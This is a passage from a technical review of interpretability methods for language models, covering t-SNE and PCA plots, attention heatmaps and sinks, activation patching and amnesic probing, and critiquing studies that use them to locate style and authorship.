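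Van der Maaten and Hinton thought it fairly harmless to run t-SNE several times and keep the best map, because the aim is to see the structure of the data at hand. This is reasonable if "best" means the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence. But choosing the map on which the labels separate best creates the same selection problem as choosing the best of 1,024 heads.

### Biologists' dispute over the plots

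Biologists use t-SNE heavily to plot cells by the activity of their genes, and they have argued more than other researchers about whether they should. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in plots made by t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared.

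They also built a method that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By their measures, which compared distances between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE or UMAP. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures score how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE isn't designed to do. They checked instead whether a cell's neighbours on the plot were of the same type. Classifying cells by their neighbours was over 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62% with the elephant and with PCA, a linear method. Fewer than 40% of the original neighbours were still neighbours in any of the plots, but the new ones tended to be cells of the same type. The original studies had found these types by clustering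 the same gene data, which could favour t-SNE, but a simulation with known types gave the same result.

Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then validate in the original data. This seems right. The plots show large differences well, and the largest differences between texts are often in topic, source or layout. An early t-SNE plot of a language model's activations can therefore reveal a confound that researchers hadn't thought to balance. It is much less likely to reveal a subtle property such as an author's rhythm, even though a probe may find that property easily.

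### Comparing plots across layers

Papers sometimes include a row of t-SNE plots, one per layer, in which the colours start mixed and gradually separate. There are several reasons not to read such a row as a depth profile.

Each plot has its own scale. The widths σᵢ adapt to each layer's distances, so multiplying every distance by five doesn't change the plot. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change it either. Two layers can therefore have equally wide gaps on their plots even though the classes are three times as far apart as neighbours in one layer and only 4% farther apart than neighbours in the other.

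A small change in the activations can also rearrange a whole plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from each other and changed the squared distances by at most about 1%. Different changes of this size produced strikingly different plots. Activations with many noisy dimensions are close to this case because all their distances are similar. If clusters appear suddenly between layers 11 and 12, the activations may therefore have barely changed.

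The property can also fade from the plots while the probe scores stay the same. Suppose a later layer doubles the standard deviation of the noise in the 127 uninformative dimensions of the earlier example. The probe can still classify 84% of texts correctly, because the informative dimension hasn't changed. But the standard deviation of the squared distances rises from about 32 to about 128, so the difference of 4 is even harder to see. A few outlier dimensions could also hide the difference.

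Starting every layer's plot from the same positions makes individual texts easier to follow along the row, but it doesn't make the gaps comparable.

### Checks to run beside a plot

1. Draw the plot with several random seeds and several perplexities, say 5, 15, 30 and 50, all well below the number of texts. Only patterns that recur are worth discussing. Kobak and Berens recommend starting from PCA coordinates, which preserves more of the large-scale arrangement and makes the plot reproducible. It also hides how much the result depends on the start, so a few random starts are still useful.
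2. Recolour the same dots by length, topic, essay question, author and source.
3. In the original activations, calculate the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that have the same label, and compare it with the share after shuffling the labels. This number, unlike the gap on a plot, can be compared between layers.
4. Print the score of a probe beside each plot, tested on authors or essay questions that it was not trained on.

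The last two checks can give different results. If the probe does well but neighbours share the property only slightly more often than chance, the property can be decoded but accounts for little of the difference between texts, as in the 128-dimension example. If the plot shows clear clusters but the probe fails on new essay questions, the clusters probably reflect the questions.

### PCA and the leading axes of style

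Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two directions preserves distances along them and ignores all the others. PCA can also place new texts on the same axes, which t-SNE can't do directly.

PCA can reveal a difference between classes that t-SNE misses. In the 128-dimension example, the informative dimension has a variance of 2 across all the texts (1 from noise and 1 from the gap between classes), while the others have a variance of 1. With 1,000 texts, the first PCA axis would point mostly along the informative dimension, and a cut-off on that axis would classify about 81% of texts correctly. With 100 texts, chance patterns in the noise would usually determine the first axis. If two other properties, such as topic and length, vary more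 than style does, style won't appear on a two-axis PCA plot.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 completions of the same prompt to reduce variation in topic, which can obscure style. They averaged the next-to-last layer's activations over each completion and kept the first two PCA axes. To find out what an axis represents, they shifted the model's activations in both directions along it during generation, then had a Llama model name in one word the main difference in style between the two resulting texts. Separately, annotators listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts.

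Mallavarapu and Gu found that 72.8% of the axes in Qwen3.5-4B matched something people had asked for, compared with 38.4% when they applied PCA to ordinary text embeddings of the completions and 35.3% for the activations of DeepSeek-7B-Chat. They report that formatting and structure dominate DeepSeek's leading axes, and suggest that style may lie in lower ones, which they didn't examine. If so, we can't infer much from the 35.3% about how well DeepSeek encodes style.

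The 72.8% may be somewhat too high, because a match required only that the two labels be fairly similar in meaning, and a label like "formality" would suit almost any prompt. Comparing each axis with the requests for a different prompt would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. The study also didn't control for length or formatting, and it covered only one layer, so it can't show where in the model these axes emerge.

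Icard, Zve and colleagues (*Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, 2025) tested whether topic or style spreads texts out more in embedding space. They used 73 of Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retell one bus journey in different styles, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one style. GPT-4o rewrote Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles, so the four groups cover every combination of one or many topics with one or many styles. They used French and English versions of the texts and 12 embedding models.

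Fénéon's originals were more spread out than Queneau's in 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 in English, which suggests that topic matters more than style. Varying the style increased the spread in every model when the topics also varied, but it reduced the spread in 4 models in French and 7 in English when every text was about the bus journey.

However, each comparison that changes only topic or only style is confounded because it compares human texts with GPT-4o's rewrites. Comparing the two sets of originals avoids this, but changes topic and style together.

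The measurement is also questionable. Icard and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and measured how far each text lay from the centre of its group, averaging over 30 random seeds, so they measured the size of clusters on a plot. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists failure to capture variation in density as a known fault of both UMAP and t-SNE, and averaging over seeds doesn't correct a distortion that every run shares. It is plausible that topic has the greater influence, and this would help explain why t-SNE plots so often group texts by subject. Measuring the same distances in the original embeddings would test it directly.

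## Reading attention heatmaps

Papers that probe attention heads often include a coloured grid called an attention heatmap, a term used for two kinds of grid. In the first, the rows and columns are the tokens of a single text, and each cell's colour shows one head's attention weight from the row's token to the column's token. In the second, the rows are layers, the columns are heads, and the colour shows a probe's score, as in Chi and colleagues' grids for essay quality.

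A token grid shows one head's attention on one text. For a 200-token essay, each grid has 40,000 cells, almost half of them empty in a GPT-type model, and Llama-2-7B-chat produces 1,024 grids. A grid shows which positions the head attends to, but not what it copies from them. It is also computed without labels for style or quality, so any link to either is the reader's interpretation.

A layer-by-head grid summarises many labelled texts in one number per head. It shows which heads a property can be decoded from, but not which words those heads attend to. A probe may do well on a head that spreads its attention evenly over a text and fail on one with a striking token pattern.

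### What the weights leave out

To compute its weights, a head turns the activation at position i into a query vector qᵢ and the activation at each position j into a key vector kⱼ. With d for the length of these vectors,

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where the sum covers every position the head can draw on. The head then adds to the residual stream at position i the vector

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

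where f(xⱼ) is the activation at position j after multiplication by two more of the head's learned matrices. A token heatmap shows α and leaves out f. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the whole term, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

Suppose a head can draw on three tokens:

| Token | qᵢ·kⱼ / √d | Attention weight | Length of f(xⱼ) | Contribution |
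|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "He" | 0.7 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| "whispered" | 0.0 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.58 |

The start marker would be the darkest cell in the heatmap, yet it contributes least, and "whispered" would be the palest but contributes most.

Length can mislead too, because long vectors may cancel each other out or point in directions unrelated to style. If a probe has found a style direction w in the residual stream, αᵢⱼ w·f(xⱼ) gives token j's contribution along it.

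Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. For most tokens the correction is modest, since the length of f typically varied by about 22% either side of its average. The correction is large for the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, for which weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary words. BERT's heads put large weights on separators and punctuation, but these tokens contributed little to the heads' output.

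Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). A heatmap of BERT's weights would therefore exaggerate how much the heads gather from function words and punctuation, which are among the best stylistic clues to authorship. A model fine-tuned to recognise authors may behave differently, so the lengths need to be measured in the model under study.

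### Attention sinks

Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't avoid gathering information by giving every token a low weight. It can gather almost nothing, though, by putting most of its weight on a token whose f is nearly zero, called an attention sink. The sink is often the separator in BERT and the first token in GPT-type models. *What Does BERT Look At?* suggested that heads attend to the separator as a way of doing nothing, and found that changing those weights had little effect on BERT's predictions. The small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this interpretation.

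An attention sink can spoil a heatmap in two ways. If it takes 0.9 of the weight, all the other cells look blank. If the researcher removes the sink and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, a token with a weight of 0.01 rises to 0.1 and looks important, though the head hardly used it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel*, show how easily sinks can confuse the interpretation of a head. They trained a logistic probe on attention weights to find the sentences in a document that help to answer a question. For each sentence and each head, they divided the total weight from the last prompt token to the sentence by the total weight from that token to the document. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct has 336 heads, so each sentence had 336 of these numbers, and the probe learned one coefficient for each head. They also drew the coefficients as a layer-by-head grid. Its colours show how one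 probe combines all the heads, not how well each head does by itself, although it looks like a grid of probe scores.

For seven heads with strongly negative coefficients, they measured where the attention went in 100 questions:

| Head | Sinks | Question | Evidence sentences | Other context | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 11 | 96% | 3% | 0% | 1% | −8.15 |
| Layer 11, head 1 | 89% | 5% | 1% | 4% | −13.16 |
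| Layer 3, head 0 | 74% | 18% | 1% | 3% | −12.83 |
| Layer 3, head 5 | 74% | 3% | 4% | 18% | −9.11 |
| Layer 3, head 10 | 8% | 84% | 0% | 2% | −10.22 |
| Layer 21, head 9 | 1% | 98% | 0% | 1% | −9.95 |
| Layer 14, head 5 | 0% | 85% | 3% | 6% | −9.47 |

Head 1 in layer 11 has the most negative coefficient and puts 89% of its attention on sinks. The probe probably saw little or none of that 89%, because its inputs leave out special tokens, the question and the rest of the prompt, so the coefficient is not good evidence that the probe learned to discount sinks. Its input from this head comes from the roughly 5% of attention that falls on the document. The negative coefficient means that a sentence with a larger share of that 5% is less likely to be evidence when the inputs from the other 335 heads are held fixed. In addition, three of the seven heads attend mainly to the question rather than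 to sinks.

Setting all the negative coefficients to zero lowered the average score on 12 tasks from 35.87 to 34.71, and a single task accounted for about two fifths of the drop. Zhang and colleagues didn't refit the positive coefficients, which the probe had learned together with the negative ones, so the drop might be smaller for a probe restricted to positive coefficients from the start.

### From an author's name back to the text

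Hicke and Mimno used the attention weights of a Flan-T5 XL model to look for the words that define a literary style. They had fine-tuned the model to name the author or genre of a sentence. Its encoder processes the sentence, and its decoder writes the answer, drawing on the sentence through cross-attention heads. For each test sentence, they supplied every possible answer in turn, right and wrong, and recorded the attention weights from the answer's tokens to each token of the sentence.

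The raw attention numbers weren't much help because rare words had the highest average attention and common words had the highest total. Hicke and Mimno therefore adapted "fightin' words", a statistical method that uses word frequencies to find the words that best distinguish two collections of texts. They replaced the word counts with total attention, compared each author with all the others, and listed the twenty most and twenty least distinctive tokens. They did the same for genres.

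Punctuation made up 16% of the most distinctive tokens for authors and 12% for genres. The researchers conclude that punctuation seems slightly more important to an author's style than to a genre's, but the difference is too small to support this by itself. Pronouns made up 11.5% of the genre tokens, which can't be a share of 100 tokens (twenty for each of five genres) but would be 23 of 200, so the count apparently includes the least distinctive tokens too. The difference in punctuation is then eight genre tokens out of 200, which could be chance.

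The lists may also reflect how often each author uses a token more than how the model attends to it. Suppose every semicolon receives an attention weight of 0.01, whoever wrote the sentence. An author with 100 semicolons then has a total of 1.0 and an author with 40 has 0.4, so the semicolon looks distinctive of the first author even though the model treats every semicolon alike. In the actual lists, the semicolon is among the most distinctive tokens for Charlotte Brontë and among the least distinctive for Arnold Bennett. Running the original method on token counts alone would show how much of each list comes from attention.

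Some entries in the lists of distinctive tokens in Hicke and Mimno's preprint can't reflect style, because they are fragments of the prompt. Every input began with "AUTHOR" and a colon, and "AU", "TH" and "OR" are all among the twenty most distinctive tokens for Henry James. The colon is on the lists for Brontë, E. M. Forster and D. H. Lawrence, and some of the attention it received must have gone to the colon in the prompt.

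Hicke and Mimno have better evidence about punctuation from a simpler experiment, in which they removed it from the test sentences. The language models became slightly worse at naming authors, but their accuracy at naming genres hardly changed or even improved. This agrees with the attention lists and is more convincing, because the experiment changes the input and measures the effect on the answer. In the same experiments, shuffling the words of a sentence was among the most damaging changes, and it left Flan-T5 XL less accurate than a classifier that only counts words. Word order evidently matters a great deal to how this model recognises style, which a list of tokens can't show.

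When the supplied name was wrong, the most distinctive tokens included many capitalised words, probably the first words of sentences. Hicke and Mimno suggest that the model concentrates its attention on these words when it is uncertain, as it would on an attention sink. If so, a researcher who drew heatmaps only for the model's mistakes might wrongly conclude that sentence openings indicate style.

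### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the words with high attention weights are the reason for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and were then the standard design. A single attention layer on top combined the network's word-by-word vectors into one vector, which the model used to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive.

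They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the prediction after removing the word. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with removal. The other two measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

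Then they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are enough to identify the disease. For patients whom the model classed as diabetic, changing the weights did change the prediction.

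Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each review, with no guarantee that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than those found one review at a time. They also showed that some of the tasks were poor tests because the network hardly needed attention for them. On two news-topic tasks, setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01.

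Their most interesting experiment gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation:

| Source of the weights | F1, IMDb reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Taken from a network trained to have different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

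The recurrent network's own weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't establish that the network relied on those words, since its vector for each word can include information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused their low correlations. In a version of the model without it, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

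The mixing is an even greater concern in a language model. By layer 20, the activation at "whispered" may include information from much of the preceding text. The column label in a heatmap is the input token at that position, which may have little to do with what the head copies from there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful (the model's actual reason) or only plausible to a person. Locating a property requires a faithful explanation, and neither paper claims that attention weights reliably provide one.

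In another experiment from 2019, described in the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, reviewed the debate and judged that it had neither proved nor disproved the value of attention as explanation. Their own mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer led them to favour gradients and methods that alter the input, partly because attention weights are never negative and so can't distinguish a word that pushes a prediction up from one that pushes it down.

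The most useful progress came from asking which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to identify the parts of a prompt that influence a model's answer. They removed random parts of the prompt, measured how the probability of the answer changed, and learned one coefficient θ for each head so that

score of a passage = Σ θₗₕ × (attention from the answer to the passage by head h in layer l)

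predicted those changes. The coefficients then worked on new prompts without further removals, about as well as methods that repeat the removals every time. Simply averaging the heads could be quite inaccurate. In one example, a model had to give the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

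*Sentinel* reports a similar result. When the same small model chose the sentences, *Sentinel*'s learned combination of heads scored 35.87 on average, compared with 28.72 for raw attention. Attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about what a model uses, but a heatmap of one head, or of the average across heads, doesn't show which heads' weights to trust. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as removal experiments or labels.

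### Testing what a heatmap suggests

Suppose a heatmap of a passage by Brontë shows a head with dark columns at the semicolons. Running the same head on a version with the same content in a plainer style can test whether this pattern is specific to her style. Suppose semicolons are 3% of the tokens in Brontë's passage and get 9% of the attention weight, while in the plainer version they are 1% of the tokens and get 3% of the weight. In both texts, their share of the weight is three times their share of the tokens. The head therefore responds to semicolons in either style, and the heatmaps differ only because Brontë's passage has more of them. Such a head could still pass information about semicolon frequency to later layers, but it isn't specific to Brontë's style.

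A similar test is to change the instruction while keeping the text the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each question with another about the same document, the sentences their probe chose were less useful for answering the original question, and the answer score fell from 29.6% to 6.9%. For essays, a researcher could ask the model to grade the grammar and then the vocabulary. If a head's weights on the essay stay the same, its pattern isn't evidence of anything specific to grammar.

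One passage is never enough to show what a head attends to. Among 1,024 heatmaps, a few will seem to match almost any feature, so the researcher should choose the head using some texts and measure it on others, as with probes. Tokens don't line up between texts, so the researcher has to average attention by category, such as punctuation, pronouns and names, and report the first token separately. The researcher should also report averages weighted by ‖f(xⱼ)‖, because a preference for punctuation that disappears after weighting was probably an attention sink.

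Similar heatmaps in two models are weak evidence that both rely on the same words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The models' attention patterns agreed about as well for single words as for whole sentences, but their agreement about the effects of removing text fell from 0.451 for sentences to 0.168 for words.

The remaining check is to ablate the head by replacing its output with its average over many texts. If the model still names authors as accurately, the head wasn't necessary for that task, even if its heatmap suggested it was, but another head may have made up for the loss. If accuracy falls, the head contributed something, though perhaps not what the heatmap suggested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes ablation as the strongest available test but warns that it can put the model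 in a state it never normally reaches, and that one head may have several roles. Ablating other heads in the same layer shows how much damage to expect from ablating any head there. Testing the model on a second task, such as naming the topic, shows whether the damage is specific to authorship.

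## Restoring and erasing information to test which layers are used

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its output changes. They can restore information that a damaged text has lost, or erase information that a probe has found.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching needs two texts that lead the model to different outputs. Suppose a language model rates summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. One summary is correct (the clean text), and a copy of it names the wrong city (the corrupted text). The researcher then:

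1. runs the model on the clean summary and stores its activations;
2. runs it on the corrupted summary and records the rating;
3. runs it on the corrupted summary again, replacing the activations at one chosen place with the stored ones;
4. measures how far the rating moves back towards the clean one.

The usual measure is

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupted) / (X_clean − X_corrupted),

where X is a number computed from the output. For ratings, X can be the average of the five possible ratings weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If X is 3.8 for the clean summary, 2.8 for the corrupted one and 3.5 after patching, the effect is 0.7/1.0 = 0.7. An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean rating, and 0 means that it did nothing.

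The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted ratings are close. Suppose they are 3.80 and 3.78, and the patch happens to raise the rating by 0.06. The effect is then 0.06/0.02 = 3, whereas the same rise in the first example would give 0.06. One such pair among 20 adds 0.15 to the average effect. Researchers can drop pairs with a small gap, trim the extreme values, or divide the average rise by the average gap instead of averaging the ratios. They can also count how often the patch restores the correct ranking of two texts, which avoids division but ignores how far apart the two ratings are.

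The shape of the resulting curve depends heavily on what the patch replaces. Take two texts of equal length that differ in one word before the end, and a GPT-type model:

| Residual stream replaced at | Effect when replaced at the embedding | Effect when replaced after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Every position | 1 | 1 |
| The changed word only | 1 | 0 |
| The last token only | 0 | 1 |

At the embedding, the changed word is the only difference between the two runs, so restoring it there makes the rest of the run identical to the clean run. By the last layer, the other positions have already used information from the wrong word, so correcting it no longer restores the output. The last token's curve has to rise from 0 to 1 for any property, so only the depth at which it rises is informative. Replacing every position at a layer can't help locate a property, because the next layer then receives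 exactly the input it had in the clean run, and the output matches the clean run whichever layer is chosen.

Researchers can also replace only what one layer's attention heads or MLP block adds to the residual stream. This comes closer to measuring that layer's contribution, and the curve of effects across layers can then take any shape.

### A puzzle in the authorship results

The curves for Kulumba and colleagues' authorship models are hard to reconcile with the first row of that table. The three fine-tuned models compare passages token by token, by pairs of neighbouring tokens, or by averaged vectors. Probes gave nearly identical maps for all three, although the token-by-token model had a retrieval score of 0.485 and the averaged-vector model had 0.121.

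Kulumba and colleagues then used patching to find the layer where clean activations restored the correct ranking, which puts a passage by the same author ahead of one by someone else. They called the first layer to restore this ranking in more than 75% of cases the decisive layer. It was layer 10 for averaging, layer 16 for token-by-token comparison and layer 15 for neighbouring pairs. In the token-by-token model, patching at layers 3 to 12 restored the ranking only 30–40% of the time, less often than chance.

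If the patch had replaced the whole residual stream at every position, it would always have restored the ranking, whichever layer was patched. The patch must therefore have left part of the corrupted run in place. It may have covered only some of the tokens, perhaps because the two passages differed in length and the extra tokens had no counterpart. Or it may have replaced only what a single layer adds to the stream. This second explanation seems unlikely, because patching at layer 13 or above restored the ranking almost perfectly in the averaging model, so what each of those layers adds would have to be enough by itself.

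If some tokens stayed corrupted, the curve would tend to rise with depth anyway. ModernBERT-base has 22 layers, so after a patch at layer 3 the restored tokens go through 19 more layers in which they can draw on the corrupted ones, compared with only two after a patch at layer 20. The decisive layer would then partly measure how many layers of this mixing the restored tokens can go through before the patch stops working, so "layer 10" should not be read as the layer where the passage's author is identified.

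The retrieval gap and the matching probe maps don't depend on the patching. The later rise in the token-by-token model is also a real difference and appeared in all three groups of test texts, but it may come partly from how the models compare passages. An average changes in proportion to the number of tokens restored, whereas a few corrupted tokens can cause errors in a method that looks for the best match for each token. Scoring each encoder's patched activations both ways would separate the two explanations.

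The results during training are better evidence that the encoder itself changed. In the averaging model, the rise moved down from the uppermost layers after 500 training steps to near layer 15 after 3,000, near layer 13 after 10,000 and near layer 9 at the end. The comparison method stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the shift.

### Tracing an error through a model that grades summaries

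Patching is easier to interpret when the two texts differ in one known place. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) built such pairs to study two models fine-tuned to grade text, Themis (based on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (based on Mistral-7B). They had GPT-4o insert one error into each news summary and list the tokens it had changed. Four of the eight types of error make a summary less readable: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, and misordered words or sentences. The other four make it inaccurate: a swapped name, a swapped number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, and a negation or opposite.

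They patched the outputs of the attention and MLP parts separately. At the changed word, restoring the MLP output had most of its effect in layers 0 to 5. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, restoring the attention output in Themis had most of its effect in layers 13 to 15. Restoring the MLP output there mattered from about layer 17 and had its largest effect at layer 31. A natural interpretation is that attention heads bring information about the error to the last token around layers 13 to 15, and later MLP blocks turn it into a rating. Prometheus had a similar but more spread-out pattern, with attention effects as late as layer 30.

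Vasava and Jiang used the logit lens to find out at which layer the rating becomes readable. The logit lens applies a model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. In Themis, the rating digits had almost no probability up to layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply, fastest at layer 26. In Prometheus, it rose fastest at layer 25.

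The models probably reach their judgement before these layers. The logit lens detects a rating only when it is in the form that the output needs, and the last token had received information about the error roughly ten layers earlier. A trained probe might predict the rating well before layer 25. The steep rise also came at the same layer for all eight types of error, and the original Llama-3-8B had one at layer 28, so these models may prepare any one-digit answer at this stage. Asking them to count the sentences in the summary would test this.

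Vasava and Jiang compare the fine-tuned model with the original Llama to show what fine-tuning adds. They report that fine-tuning cut the average effect of MLP blocks below layer 15 from 0.056 to 0.010 and barely changed that of later blocks, from 0.131 to 0.125. But 0.125 matches their result for swapped names alone. Their average over all eight types of error is 0.151, so the later blocks may have become slightly more important.

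They also tested each of the 1,024 attention heads by setting its output to zero while the model graded a corrupted summary. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30.2% of the heads whose removal had a clear effect, 4.8 times as many as if these heads were spread evenly across layers. Some of these heads pushed towards the rating for the corrupted summary, and others pushed against it. In Prometheus, layers 10 to 15 contained 39.9% of such heads, only about twice as many as if they were spread evenly.

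Vasava and Jiang conclude that the heads in layers 10 and 11 implement Themis's verdict. This seems too strong, since about 70% of the heads with a clear effect are in other layers. Setting a head to zero also removes its output at every position, including in the article and the instructions. The heads in layers 10 and 11 may therefore help the model read the prompt in general, which would explain equally well why the same layers appeared for every type of error. Removing these heads while the model does an unrelated task with the same article would help to distinguish the two explanations.

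Their results also describe only errors that affected the models' ratings. For patches around the changed word, they dropped every pair whose expected ratings differed by less than 0.05, to avoid unstable ratios. Only about 25–40% of the readability pairs passed this filter, compared with 50–70% of the accuracy pairs. The models could process errors that have little effect on their ratings in a quite different way.

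### Why style is harder to trace than a wrong name

Vasava and Jiang excluded changes of style because these involve many tokens at once and are entangled with meaning. A wrong name occupies a specific place in the text, so researchers can restore the activations there one layer at a time and watch the effect fade as other positions take up the information. A formal rewrite of an informal summary might change 40 tokens and add 15 more. If each of the 40 contributed equally to the model's representation of formality, restoring one would produce only 1/40 (0.025) of the total effect, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Restoring all of them would have a large effect, but it would also restore every difference in vocabulary and emphasis between the two versions.

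The added tokens also make patching difficult. Patching requires matching positions in one text to positions in the other, and after a rewrite many positions often have no good match. Even misspellings caused this problem, because Llama's tokenizer splits a misspelled word into a different number of tokens from the correct one. For some measurements of spelling in Themis, as few as about 20 pairs remained, and in the original Llama none did.

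Researchers can still trace style in part. If the same instruction follows both versions of a text, the instruction's tokens line up, and patching them shows by which layer they have received information about the difference between the versions. This doesn't identify which words the information came from, or show whether the difference is in style or content. Comparing several rewrites that make the same change in style but different changes in wording would help separate style from content.

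### Erasing what a probe has found

Erasure needs no second text. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed from BERT's activations the information that a linear probe had used, then tested how well BERT could still predict words. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, the part of an activation h along w can be subtracted:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

For h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The new dot product, w·h′, is 0, as it is for every text after this change, so the probe can no longer distinguish between texts. Other directions may still reveal the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until the probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

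Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. The results are for BERT's last layer, where each vector has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
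|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing the boundaries did not harm BERT's word predictions. BERT evidently doesn't need them in linear form at this layer. An earlier layer may have already used them.

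Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, with six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The order of the properties by damage also exactly matches their order by number of directions removed, which ranges from 22 for the end of a phrase to 738 for syntactic role. Subtracting the damage from removing random directions raises the correlation between probe accuracy and damage to about 0.6, which is still not significant. The results show that a decodable property can be unimportant for a task, but they don't show that probe accuracy is unrelated to importance.

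The result for syntactic role is also doubtful. The procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions was nearly as destructive. When the researchers hid the target words, as in BERT's training, the two removals gave identical scores of 4.67%. By the paper's own rule, this result provides no evidence that BERT uses syntactic roles.

Erasing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions of some words far more than others. With the target words hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one case and "of" with "say" in another. Function words such as these are among the best clues to authorship, so erasing part of speech from a model that recognises authors could also remove much of its information about style.

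Elazar and colleagues then erased each property from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. With the words visible, a probe could identify the 12 parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing them did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, 41 percentage points more than removing random directions. Named entities also mattered most at layer 11 (31 points). With the words hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, and named entities at layer 4.

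The peak at layer 11 conflicts with the pipeline account of BERT, which places part of speech early. But the peak may only reflect how few layers were left to restore the erased information. When the researchers erased part of speech in the first seven layers, probes on the following layers could read it again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the upper layers, accuracy stayed 17 to 46 points below normal. A layer can therefore use a property heavily and still seem unimportant, because later layers restore the property from what remains.

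The results for hidden words fit this explanation. The input doesn't include the identity of these words, so the model has less information from which to restore what was erased. After part of speech was erased at layer 2, probes on every later layer were only 33–42% accurate for these words, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

### When the answer is decodable but the model gets it wrong

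The phrase boundaries were decodable but unnecessary. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the decodable property is the one the models were asked about. Six language models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and Laubrock compared their answers with those of probes on their activations.

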